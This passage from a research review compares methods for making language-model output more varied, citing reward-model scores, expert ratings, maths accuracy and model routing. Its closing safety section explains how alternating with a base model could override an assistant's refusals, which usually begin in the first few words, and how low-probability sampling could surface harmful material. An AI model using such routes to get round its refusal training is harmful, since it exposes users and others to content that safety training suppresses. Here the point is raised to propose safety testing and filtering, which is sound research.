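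These figures average over two measures of quality, the Skywork reward model and how predictable the text is to the assistant. The second favours bland writing by definition, and it was the only measure used in the main test on long creative writing. In that test, plots and emotional arcs became more varied at a similar level of predictability, but we can't tell from it whether the stories were good.

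On general requests, the reward model scored the assistant and the combined method almost equally, at 5.93 and 5.85, but four expert annotators rated the combined method higher. They gave the assistant 2.83 out of 5 and the combined method 4.04 on NoveltyBench, and 3.44 and 3.83 on the chatbot conversations. They also found the combined method's answers more diverse in 79% of comparisons on NoveltyBench and 64% on the chatbot conversations. By the human ratings, the combined method improved both quality and variety, but the reward model's scores don't reflect the gain in quality. The reward model may favour bland text, or it could just as well be insensitive to whatever the annotators liked.

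A program can check answers to school mathematics problems, so grading them doesn't depend on taste. On these problems, the combined method's solutions were more varied than the assistant's at similar accuracy. This is clean evidence against a necessary trade-off between variety and quality, although different ways of reaching a correct answer are very unlike different stories.

At settings that favour variety, the method's responses tend to end too early, which is a practical problem for fiction. The researchers suggest detecting short outputs and starting again.

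A simpler way to combine models is to choose one for each prompt. Liu and colleagues trained a small program to predict which of their 18 models would give the best set of answers. Using the program's choices scored 26.3%, against 23.8% for always using the best single model, a version of OLMo 2 with only 1 billion parameters. This is a better compromise between quality and variety, but only quality improved. The average quality score rose from 3.0 to 3.6, while the number of different answers out of 50 fell from 42.6 to 38.1.

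### Safety is mostly unmeasured

Verbalized sampling is the only one of these remedies with a reported safety check. Zhang and colleagues found that it did not reduce safety or factual accuracy. This is plausible because the method doesn't change the model, so the model keeps whatever it learned about refusing harmful requests. However, some versions of the prompt ask for responses with a probability below 10%, which could include material that training made rare for good reason.

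The two studies that trained models on stories tested quality and variety but not safety. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos screened some of their books for toxic and explicit passages. That lowers one risk, but it may also have removed the kind of dark material that keeps fiction from being bland.

Taking turns with a base model poses the most obvious danger, because a base model has had no safety training. Wang and colleagues warn that more diversity could amplify harmful output and recommend pairing the method with ordinary content filters. They also found that the base model contributes most at the start of a response. A refusal usually begins in the first few words, so the base model may have the most control when the assistant would have refused. Researchers could test this by sending harmful requests at several thresholds and counting the violations at each level of variety.
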